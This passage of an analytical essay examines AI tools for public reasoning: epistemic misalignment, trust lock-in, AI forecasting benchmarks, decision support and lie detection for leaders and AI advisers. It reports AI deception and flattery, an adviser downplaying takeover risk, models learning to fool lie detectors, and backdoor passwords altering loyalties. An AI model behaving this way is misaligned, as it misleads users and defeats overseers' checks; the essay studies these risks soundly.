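Supporters of AI for epistemics also worry about the checkers. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought names two dangers as the most serious. One is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. The other is trust lock-in, in which people come to rely on a tool that does not deserve their trust and then cannot easily stop using it.

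Epistemic misalignment comes from having no way to check an AI's answers. A developer can score a weather forecaster against the weather, but to improve a tool that clarifies difficult concepts, she has to ask people whether its explanations helped. People are poor judges of this because they may prefer a satisfying explanation to a correct one, and training would then make the tool's explanations more satisfying. Using more computing power might move the tool further from what she wanted.

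A mild version of this problem already exists on X. The AI writer that produces half of the notes learns from volunteers' ratings, filters out drafts that those volunteers would probably dislike, and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. This pushes the writer towards accuracy if the volunteers reward accuracy, but if they share a mistaken belief across party lines, it pushes the writer towards that belief, and the writer's success rate would not reveal the error.

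A developer might try to avoid this problem by having AI systems judge the answers, but then someone has to check the AI judges. Forethought is concerned about whether small errors would shrink or grow as each system helped to train the next. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first judge has a bias of 2 per cent. If each generation passed on half of its bias, less than a tenth of 1 per cent would remain after five generations. If each passed on one and a half times its bias, the bias would grow to about 15 per cent. Whether errors shrink or grow therefore matters more than the size of the first error, and nobody yet knows how to measure this for questions without clear answers.

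Wei Dai, who has proposed AI advisers that recommend a pause, has long worried about philosophical questions for this reason. He discusses the concern in terms of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how anyone can tell whether it is going well. Forethought shares his concern and gives the moral status of digital minds as an example. A subtly misleading AI tool might lead people to hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or to mistreat machines that do have feelings. Later events can show that a forecast was wrong, but they might never reveal a mistake of this kind. For instance, a world full of unconscious machines could look like a success to everyone who had accepted the argument for it.

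Some questions about the risk of an AI takeover are matters of fact, such as whether a particular model lied in a particular test. But whether such lies show that a more capable successor would seize power depends on concepts and analogies that nobody can check in advance. An AI adviser that wanted power would also have reason to play down the risk, so its errors on this subject might be deliberate.

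Trust lock-in can happen without any philosophical difficulty. People adopt tools that they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre product that arrives early may keep its lead. It could also recommend itself and disparage its rivals. The experiments on conspiracy theories give some reason to take this risk seriously. With the unguarded GPT-4o, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it had misled them, but by only 0.37 after it had argued against the theory. They also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger. When Costello and colleagues pool all four of their experiments, the ranking reverses, but the difference in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The AI lost very little trust by deceiving people, at least until the researchers told them about it.

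Forethought's remedies are open methods that outsiders can audit, tools built by organisations that do not profit from misleading anyone, and early adoption of good tools. Forethought defends early adoption against the worry about lock-in by arguing that some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway, so careful people should try to get there before others do. The argument is sound for a tool whose accuracy anyone can verify, such as a forecaster with a public record. It is weaker for fact-checking on disputed subjects and weakest for conceptual questions, where even careful developers may be unable to tell whether their tool deserves the trust it is gaining.

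### From a conversation to a national debate

Laboratory effects shrink with time. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their questions to 2,782 of the people who had talked with AI systems or human experts five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

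If a campaign persuaded one adult in ten to have one such conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect remained after some months, average opinion would move by 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 points out of 100. In a country with 50 million adults, that would take five million conversations. The typical conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research. But most people in the sample of Grok's users asked it only one question, which suggests that few would seek out long political discussions with an AI every month.

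In the experiments, each person heard from only one side. In a real campaign, an AI company and its critics could both use persuasive models, and much of the effect might cancel out. Some tools avoid part of this problem because they reach people who have not asked for them. For example, everyone who sees a post also sees its context note, which takes a few seconds to read and appears only after people with different views have approved it.

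That last condition limits what notes can do for AI risk. Li and Bakker's writer did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources largely agree, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Well-informed people give very different probabilities of an AI takeover. A note correcting a false claim about a company's safety test results might win approval from both sides, but one about how worried readers should be probably would not.

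## Do forecasting and decision-support tools help those who decide?

A minister deciding whether to allow a training run needs to know things that no fact-checker can look up, such as whether the company's safeguards will hold and what its rivals will do if she refuses. Researchers know more about forecasting with AI than about other kinds of decision support, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

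### How an AI forecaster works

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds tournaments for bots and enters dozens of simple bots of its own, which it describes in its analysis of the spring 2026 tournament. For a question such as whether a state will pass a certain AI law before June, a bot searches the news and gives a summary to a language model. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. It is also told to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. It then states a probability. The model makes its forecast five times from the same summary, and the bot combines the answers, so one odd forecast has little effect.

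Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. If a state passed 4 of its last 40 bills of a certain kind, the base rate for the next one is 10 per cent. The forecaster then raises that estimate if, say, the governor has promised to sign the bill.

More elaborate systems divide the work into steps. One by Cassi AI, a forecasting start-up, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a probability estimate and a written summary of the evidence, and updates both as it searches. Elaborate systems have begun to outperform simpler ones.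 At least one of Metaculus's own bots had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way. Because the score depends so much on the outcome, one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and researchers average over many.

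If a forecaster gives 70 per cent to events that happen 70 per cent of the time, her average score will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, a little better than the coin-tosser's 0.25. If she says 90 per cent about the same events, her overconfidence raises her average to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than the coin-tosser's.

Forecasters also score better when they tell cases apart. If one AI system in ten is dangerous, a forecaster who gives every system a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous has an average score of 0.09. One who gives the dangerous system 90 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent has an average score of about 0.001.

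### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some questions come from standard data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that Cassi's system had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no model had done before.

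Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main complaint is fair. The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 scores and that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

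Another complaint is that ForecastBench shows each AI system the current market price on market questions, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either, though it came close, as did Cassi's system. This matters more to a minister who needs to know whether one company's safeguards will hold, because there is no market price for that. A system that gets much of its accuracy from prices could be much worse on such a question than its ranking suggests.

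Metaculus has more recent human scores. In each tournament, a team of about ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the ten best bots, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The score is 100 × ln(*b* / *p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the true outcome. A negative average means the bots did worse. The last column shows the probability that each average implies the bots would give to the true outcome if the professionals gave it 80 per cent.

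| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 tournament, which contradicts Good Judgment's remark that they always win "by a large margin". Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and all 274 together scored −12.08. A government would therefore do better to combine forecasts from a few good forecasters than from every model it can buy.

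Bots have also won an open contest against people. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI came first in the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner was a bot called laertes. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic, a London company, built the bot that came second. Mantic had given the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40 per cent chance when the consensus was roughly 30. Its Brier score was therefore clearly better, at 0.36 against 0.49 (lower is better), although both forecasts implied that the winner would probably lose.

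The best AI systems are about level with the best people on short-range questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares open tournaments to exhibition matches. But it also estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For an official, this speed may be worth more than a slight gain in accuracy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few people ever hired one. With AI, an office that once commissioned two forecasts a year could have hundreds.

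### From next month's news to an unprecedented catastrophe

A minister deciding whether to allow a training run usually wants to know what will happen if she refuses it. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving but still trailed top superforecasters.

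Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker, because governments tend to regulate the things that already look dangerous. Suppose risky training runs cause accidents 20 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent if the government regulates them, and safe runs cause accidents 1 per cent of the time. If the government regulates every risky run and no safe ones, regulated runs will have accidents ten times as often as unregulated ones, even though regulation halves the danger of a risky run. A forecaster could correctly put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent if the government regulates a run and 1 per cent if it does not, and a careless reader would conclude that regulation causes accidents.

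The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to find out whether AI can tell causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible with real laws.

Another difficulty is that long-range forecasts cannot be checked for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Five minutes later it gave a probability of 7 per cent. It gave sensible reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, any remedy would have to pass trials and win approval, and few people would bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness.

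A forecaster's record on AI takeover would be nearly useless even after years of waiting. One adviser might put the chance at 1 per cent a year and another at 10 per cent. Three years without a takeover have a probability of 0.97 if the first is right and 0.73 if the second is. Those three years would therefore favour the first adviser by only 1.33 to 1, which is hardly enough to change anyone's mind. The first adviser would also have the better Brier score every year until a takeover happened.

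In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months as a "lab" for learning which ways of reasoning work. Researchers would tell different AI systems to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see which ways gave the best forecasts. He wants lessons that people can state and understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. If a 100,000-word prompt gave good results but nobody could tell why, people would have no grounds to trust it on a question about the next decade.

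He also wants models trained only on older text, ideally with nothing from the past 3 years, or perhaps even the past 30 or 300. Start-ups already run their bots on snapshots of older data and adjust the bots based on the results. Going back further is difficult because later information leaks into the data. For example, publishers edit old articles. One research team solved this only by restricting its system to a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

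The lab should be able to identify arguments that fail often. But a method could do well on elections and oil prices and badly on AI, and there are signs of this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Alexander suggests that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may be wrong for AI. Some experts he consulted saw only a run of related misses, which even good forecasters will sometimes have. If Alexander is right, a lab trained mostly on ordinary news would teach its forecasters a habit that fails on AI, the subject Finnveden cares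 about most.

Short-range forecasts could still help a minister decide whether to allow the run now or wait, though they would not tell her the chance of a takeover. She could ask whether the company will report a serious fault within three months, or whether a rival will announce a larger run before the summer.

### What people do with the help

A good forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the recipient misreads or ignores it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied 991 people who could consult a language model while forecasting. Those given either of two stronger assistants were about a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker model that offered no predictions. One assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. In the main analysis, both helped about equally, so some of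 the benefit may come from thinking a question through in conversation, whatever the quality of the advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If forecasting systems are now as good as the best forecasters, an ordinary minister who adjusts their forecasts by instinct will probably make them less accurate, unless she has information the systems lack, such as what a foreign leader told her in private.

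A minister could just as easily trust the AI too much. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The researchers designed one task, a business problem, so that the model would give a plausible but wrong answer. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. They were skilled professionals working in their own field, and many still accepted the model's mistake. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a minister who has seen an AI be right fifty times may check its next answer less carefully.

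Flattery makes this worse, because developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. A system trained only on how events turned out isn't rewarded for pleasing users, so officials have good reason to prefer a forecaster with a public record to a general chatbot. Staff can also test for flattery easily by asking in one conversation how likely the safeguards are to hold, and in another, worded by someone who wants the run stopped, how likely they are to fail. If the two answers add up to much more or less than 100 per cent, the system is responding to the wording.

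### Do officials and companies use it?

Some leaders already consult AI. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected, and his office replied that he gave the chatbots no sensitive information. Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of its industry may develop, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. One of Mantic's investors told CNA that several companies and government agencies had already built its system into their work, though Mantic would not name them.

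Investors have reason to talk up demand for forecasting tools, and an agency can buy forecasts that never change a minister's mind. Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, but it never became a normal part of their analysis, and they closed it in 2020.

Finnveden guesses that human forecasting failed to spread because it wasn't useful enough. Putting numbers on predictions and keeping score makes experienced analysts somewhat better, but it doesn't let outsiders outperform experienced analysts who don't use these methods. The analysts therefore felt little pressure to change, and professional habits change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily. AI developers already measure everything numerically, so having models give probabilities and scoring them requires no change of habit. He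 also expects AI to eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that anyone who refuses to use it will fall behind.

Finnveden's argument fits the early market well. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, and a fund that ignores a better forecast soon loses money to one that uses it. A ministry has no such competitor. If it misjudges a danger, the harm may appear years later under a different government, and voters may never learn that a better forecast was available. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect AI forecasting in finance than in government, unless journalists or opposition parties start quoting the forecasts that ministers ignored.

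He does not expect governments to come first either. He weakly prefers that developers improve the tools elsewhere, where there is less friction, and offer them to officials once they work well. He is keener on starting forecasting teams inside AI companies, because if the companies' private models pull far ahead of public ones, outsiders will no longer have anything useful to offer company leaders. He worries that today's tools may not yet help enough to impress those leaders. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

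AI advisers could also recommend slowing AI down, as Dai and Goldhaber hope. A company's leaders would then be judging advice that threatened their business, and they could switch advisers or reword the question until they got a more convenient answer.

### Who gets the best advice first

A government with much better foresight than everyone else could use it to stay in power. Without breaking any law, it could call an election in the one month when it would probably win, or learn which small concession would split a protest movement. Its opponents might never understand why they kept losing. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check what the others do with them. He also hopes early demonstrations will alert people to the advantage AI companies are about to gain, and lead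 them to demand more openness.

So far the tools are fairly widespread. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If that gap held, an opposition party could by next year have a forecaster as good as the government's best one this year, although a government could still use a six-month lead to win an election.

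Even with equally good models, however, those with more data could get better advice. Mantic already feeds its system paywalled data, and a government could add intelligence reports and tax records that no opposition party is allowed to see. Between countries, no parliament or court can order the better-informed side to share. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. A government with that fear has a reason to keep its best forecaster secret, but rivals would need to see each other's forecasts to agree on how dangerous an AI system is.

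## Could lie detection make promises about AI checkable?

Even if rival governments believed the same forecast, each would still have to judge whether the other meant to keep its word. A promise to slow down is easy to make and may be easy to break in secret. Some writers on AI have therefore suggested that better lie detection could help. If a reliable test confirmed that a leader was sincere when she said she intended to keep an agreement, her rival would not have to rely on her word alone.

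### The argument from sincerity

Suppose two leaders would each honour a pause in AI development if they were sure the other would, as in the stag hunt. Neither can show that they are sincere, because a leader who planned to cheat would make the same promise. A reliable lie detector would let them prove it, and both could pause. It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where truthful answers would only confirm that each side meant to cheat.

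The test could also make it harder for company leaders and officials to hide what they know. A minister deciding whether to allow a training run could ask the chief executive if any of his staff had warned him about the safeguards. She could find out that he was concealing a warning without having to understand it.

The idea is older than today's AI systems. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), lists reliable lie detection among the technologies that might help a singleton to form. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. It could prevent dangerous arms races. An early paper by Carl Shulman on arms control for AI also suggested lie detection as a possible means of verification. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*,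 proposes scanning the brains of AGI researchers while asking them questions such as "Are you a spy?"

In later interviews, Shulman put less weight on testing people. In 2024, he told 80,000 Hours that he expected AI to help people judge what foreign leaders intend and whether politicians are lying, but he did not propose using a lie detector on anyone. He wanted people to verify the AI's honesty instead.

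Shulman did give a reason to think that lies are detectable in principle, in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Someone who tells the truth about her motives only has to remember what she was thinking, while a liar has to invent it at each point and keep the story consistent with everything other people know. He was describing someone whom well-paid observers watched every second of the day, as developers can watch an AI in training. A treaty negotiator would have less chance to catch a lie, because he might get only two hours with a president who had rehearsed.

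In the same interview with Patel, Shulman described a way to do without the test. A government cannot always know what another government is thinking, he said, but it can see the situation the other faces. If researchers proved that an AI was planning to take over, both governments would want to stop it, and each could infer that the other did too. Public evidence of the danger would then give them much of the assurance that a lie detector would. That assurance might weaken as safety measures improved, because some leaders would treat a remaining risk of 1 per cent as zero.

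Nuclear rivals managed without lie detection. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026) recalls that they could not trust each other's promises, so they needed facts they could check, such as the number of warheads. *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that similar checks inside data centres could support deals about AI between parties that do not trust each other at all. Lie detection would be most useful for whatever these checks could not cover.

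### How well people and machines detect lies

People are poor at spotting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Police officers and others whose work involves catching liars did no better.

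The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure, which change when a person is nervous. It may therefore flag an honest person who is nervous or miss a practised liar who stays calm. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that the polygraph beats chance when examiners ask about a specific event and the subjects have no training in defeating it. The council judged the test too inaccurate for screening government employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

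Voice analysis did worse in one of the few trials where the lies were real. Kelly Damphousse's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes how researchers asked more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail whether they had recently used drugs, then checked their answers with urine tests. Two commercial programs caught only about 15 per cent of those who lied.

AI systems trained on text can do better, but mainly on the kind of lie they were trained on. *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (Loconte and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time when its training included all three kinds of statement, but its accuracy fell to around chance when it was trained on two kinds and tested on the third. It seems to have learned how people lie about particular topics, such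 as their holidays, rather than how to detect lies in general.

Systems that analyse video have a similar difficulty when tested on new people. If clips of the same speaker appear in both the training and the test data, the software may learn to recognise the people who lie instead of signs of lying. The European Union paid for trials of iBorderCtrl, a system in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software analysed their faces. When a journalist from *The Intercept* tried it in 2019 and answered honestly, it classified 4 of her 16 answers as false.

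Brain scans have produced the most impressive laboratory results in lie detection, but some of those results are also among the easiest to defeat. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis et al., 2011) reported that scans identified every participant who was concealing a familiar date. Accuracy dropped to 33 per cent once participants had learned to make imperceptible finger and toe movements at the right moments. A government could teach an official a similar technique before sending him to be scanned.

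General-purpose language models cannot yet detect lies reliably. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine report twelve experiments in which AI systems judged recordings or transcripts of people. In one setting, a series of short interrogations, the AI recognised 86 per cent of the lies but only 20 per cent of the truths, because it judged most people to be lying. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is 53 per cent accuracy, about the same as a person's.

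More capable models may improve on this, but only if liars look or sound different from honest people in some consistent way. They might do better by investigating, comparing what someone says with documents and other people's accounts, but that would depend on having access to the documents.

Nobody has measured how well any of these methods work on the people who would sign an agreement about AI. Most experiments use volunteers who lie because a researcher told them to and lose little if they are caught. To train a detector for heads of government, a developer would need many recordings of them stating their intentions, with reliable labels showing which statements were lies. Historians can supply a few of those labels, usually decades after the statements were made.

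### What a test result is worth

Suppose an AI company screens 1,000 employees, of whom 10 lie about working for a foreign power. The lie detection test is right 90 per cent of the time on liars and on truth-tellers. It flags 9 of the 10 liars, but also 99 of the 990 honest employees. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, or about 8 per cent, are lying.

The forum post about scanning researchers repeats a claim by the company No Lie MRI that its test is more than 99 per cent accurate. Even at 99 per cent, about half of those flagged would be honest. The post suggests that a less accurate test could still show whom to investigate, which is fair, since investigating 108 people is easier than investigating 1,000. But the liar who passed would be among 892 employees whom their employer had less reason to watch.

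Changing the threshold for a suspicious result reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph more accurate than the Council thought likely in practice. A threshold strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Loosening it until only about 40 innocent people were flagged would mean missing 8 of the spies.

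A test is more useful for leaders than for employees, because a rival leader is far more likely to be lying than a random employee. In the earlier stag hunt, a leader facing a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe should pause if she thinks her rival's chance of pausing is above 0.44. If the risk is 11 per cent, that chance must be about 0.9. Suppose she at first thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is sincere, and he then passes a test. The last column of the table assumes that sincere leaders keep such promises 80 per cent of the time and that insincere ones never do. All these inputs are invented.

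| Accuracy of the test | Chance he is sincere, after passing | Chance he will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 67% | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A test that is right only two-thirds of the time is just good enough to change her decision at the higher risk, but even a perfect test would not change it at the lower risk, because a sincere promise is still too likely to be broken. An imperfect test could also wreck good agreements. If both leaders were sincere and both had to pass a test that was 90 per cent accurate, at least one would fail 19 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors.

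People may not use the results as carefully as this leader does. In *Lie Detection Algorithms Disrupt the Social Dynamics of Accusation Behavior*, a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 2,040 people judged written statements about weekend plans. Half of the statements were false, but people without help called only about 19 per cent of the statements lies, probably because they disliked making false accusations. The team also built an AI detector that was right about two-thirds of the time. When people could choose whether to consult it, only about a third did. But when it labelled a statement false, about 84 per cent of those people made the accusation. People who were shown its result without asking followed it much less often.

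A government that asks for such a test is like the people who chose to consult the detector. It may already suspect its rival, and a positive result would give it an excuse to act on that suspicion. In a crisis, the harm from one false positive could outweigh the good from many correct results.

### What even a perfect detector would miss

A lie detector finds statements the speaker believes to be false, so the chief executive will pass if he wrongly believes his safeguards will hold. This is a serious limit for supporters of AI for epistemics, because the unforced errors that worry Finnveden are honest mistakes. A perfect detector would catch none of them, and it might make the leaders who commit them more persuasive, since everyone would know they were sincere.

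Governments can also keep a spokesman ignorant. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, denied that the United States was behind the air attacks on Cuba, because his government had misled him. The next year the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, passed on assurances that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, and Moscow had not told him they were there. Both men would probably have passed even a perfect lie detector test. A state that wanted to hide a training run could send negotiators who had never heard of it, and a president could tell his staff not to brief him.

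Self-deception has a similar effect. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves partly because it makes them better at deceiving others. Regular testing would increase the reward for self-deception. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described a related danger in authoritarian states. If a ruling party used AI to raise its officials' scores on an index of loyalty, it might favour people who could sincerely believe the party line, even when it changed. Eventually some of these people would be making the decisions, and they would be worse informed than the cynics they had replaced.

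A rival also learns little about the future from knowing that a leader is sincere. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2018 a new president withdrew from the deal. A test of Barack Obama's sincerity would not have predicted the withdrawal. An agreement about AI might have to survive several elections, or a breakthrough that made cheating far more tempting than when the leaders signed.

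Lie detectors are therefore best suited to questions about past facts that the person must know, such as whether an engineer worked on a secret training run last year. There are also ways to make the private beliefs of company leaders and officials matter less. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using whistleblower protections and outside auditors to check what AI companies say about their models. The written summary of Shulman's interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, suggests that ignoring proven AI advice could come to seem more like falsifying accounts than making an understandable mistake. If so, a minister would find it harder to use sincere belief as an excuse.

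### Who would agree to be tested

Few of the people making these promises would have to take a lie detection test. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, a host country cannot detain diplomats or make them testify. No court could compel a foreign president to take a test either, so a treaty would have to rely on volunteers.

Honest leaders may refuse to take a lie detection test because they also have secrets to protect. An examiner who can ask about hidden data centres can also learn about the country's defences. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this trade-off in arms control generally, where the information that shows a state is complying can also help its rivals in other ways. A dishonest government can give the same reason for refusing, so a rival would learn little from a refusal.

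Domestic law restricts testing further. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs or similar lie detectors, so an American AI company could not normally screen its researchers as the forum post proposes. The Act does not bind government employers, and it lets federal agencies test some contractors who do defence or intelligence work.

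The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk when police, border or asylum authorities use them "as polygraphs or similar tools", but it does not ban AI lie detectors outright. Once the duties on suppliers of these high-risk systems take effect, suppliers will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, and make sure that they are suitably accurate and that a person can oversee them. Under the Act's preamble, a high-risk label does not make a system lawful where other laws forbid it.

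A separate rule bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It would probably stop a company from scanning employees' faces for signs of deceit, though a supplier might argue that deceit is not an emotion. These rules don't apply to systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so they might not cover a test that was part of an arms agreement.

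There are good reasons for such limits. The Decision Lab's *AI Lie Detection* raises the question of whether people have a right to keep their internal reactions private, and predicts that the technology's benefits will be uneven. The danger is greatest in a dictatorship, where a ruler with a reliable detector could ask every general whether he was plotting a coup. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, and that surveillance and other security technologies might let it prevent internal challenges for ever. A detector good enough to hold rival governments to their promises would also be good enough to use against internal challenges.

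### Testing the adviser instead

Lies may be easier to detect in AI advisers than in people, because researchers can read an AI's internal activity and run the same test thousands of times. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines an AI's lie as a statement the system believes is false, so the test must determine what the system believes. Researchers can record a model's internal activity during honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple statistical classifier to tell them apart. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, such classifiers can catch 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. Another FAR.AI post, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, suggests asking the model whether it answered everything as a fully informed user would expect. The tester then supplies the answer "yes" on the model's behalf and checks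 whether the test flags it as a lie. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, would include such tests in the evaluators' public reports, so that a minister could look up her AI adviser's record.

A lie detector's high scores in one setting may not carry over to another, as with human lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) tested three detection methods on 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four models. All three missed certain kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone could not show that the model had lied. Training against a detector can also backfire. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that some models became honest while others learned to fool the detector. For rival governments, there is also the risk that a developer could build in a secret password that changes an AI adviser's loyalties.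 Shulman told 80,000 Hours that checking for this would be hardest when one country was well ahead, because it would not want to hand over its best model for inspection. He suggested that the weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger country's under strict rules of evidence, since it is often easier to check an argument than to find it.

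## Would the tools arrive and spread in time?

A minister cannot consult an honest AI adviser that nobody has finished building, and she has little reason to trust one that reached her office last week. Even if she trusts it, her department may need months to act on its advice. Yudkowsky's claim that better public reasoning would come too late is therefore a claim about a sum. A tool can help to prevent a catastrophe only if

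*B* + *D* + *I* < *C*,

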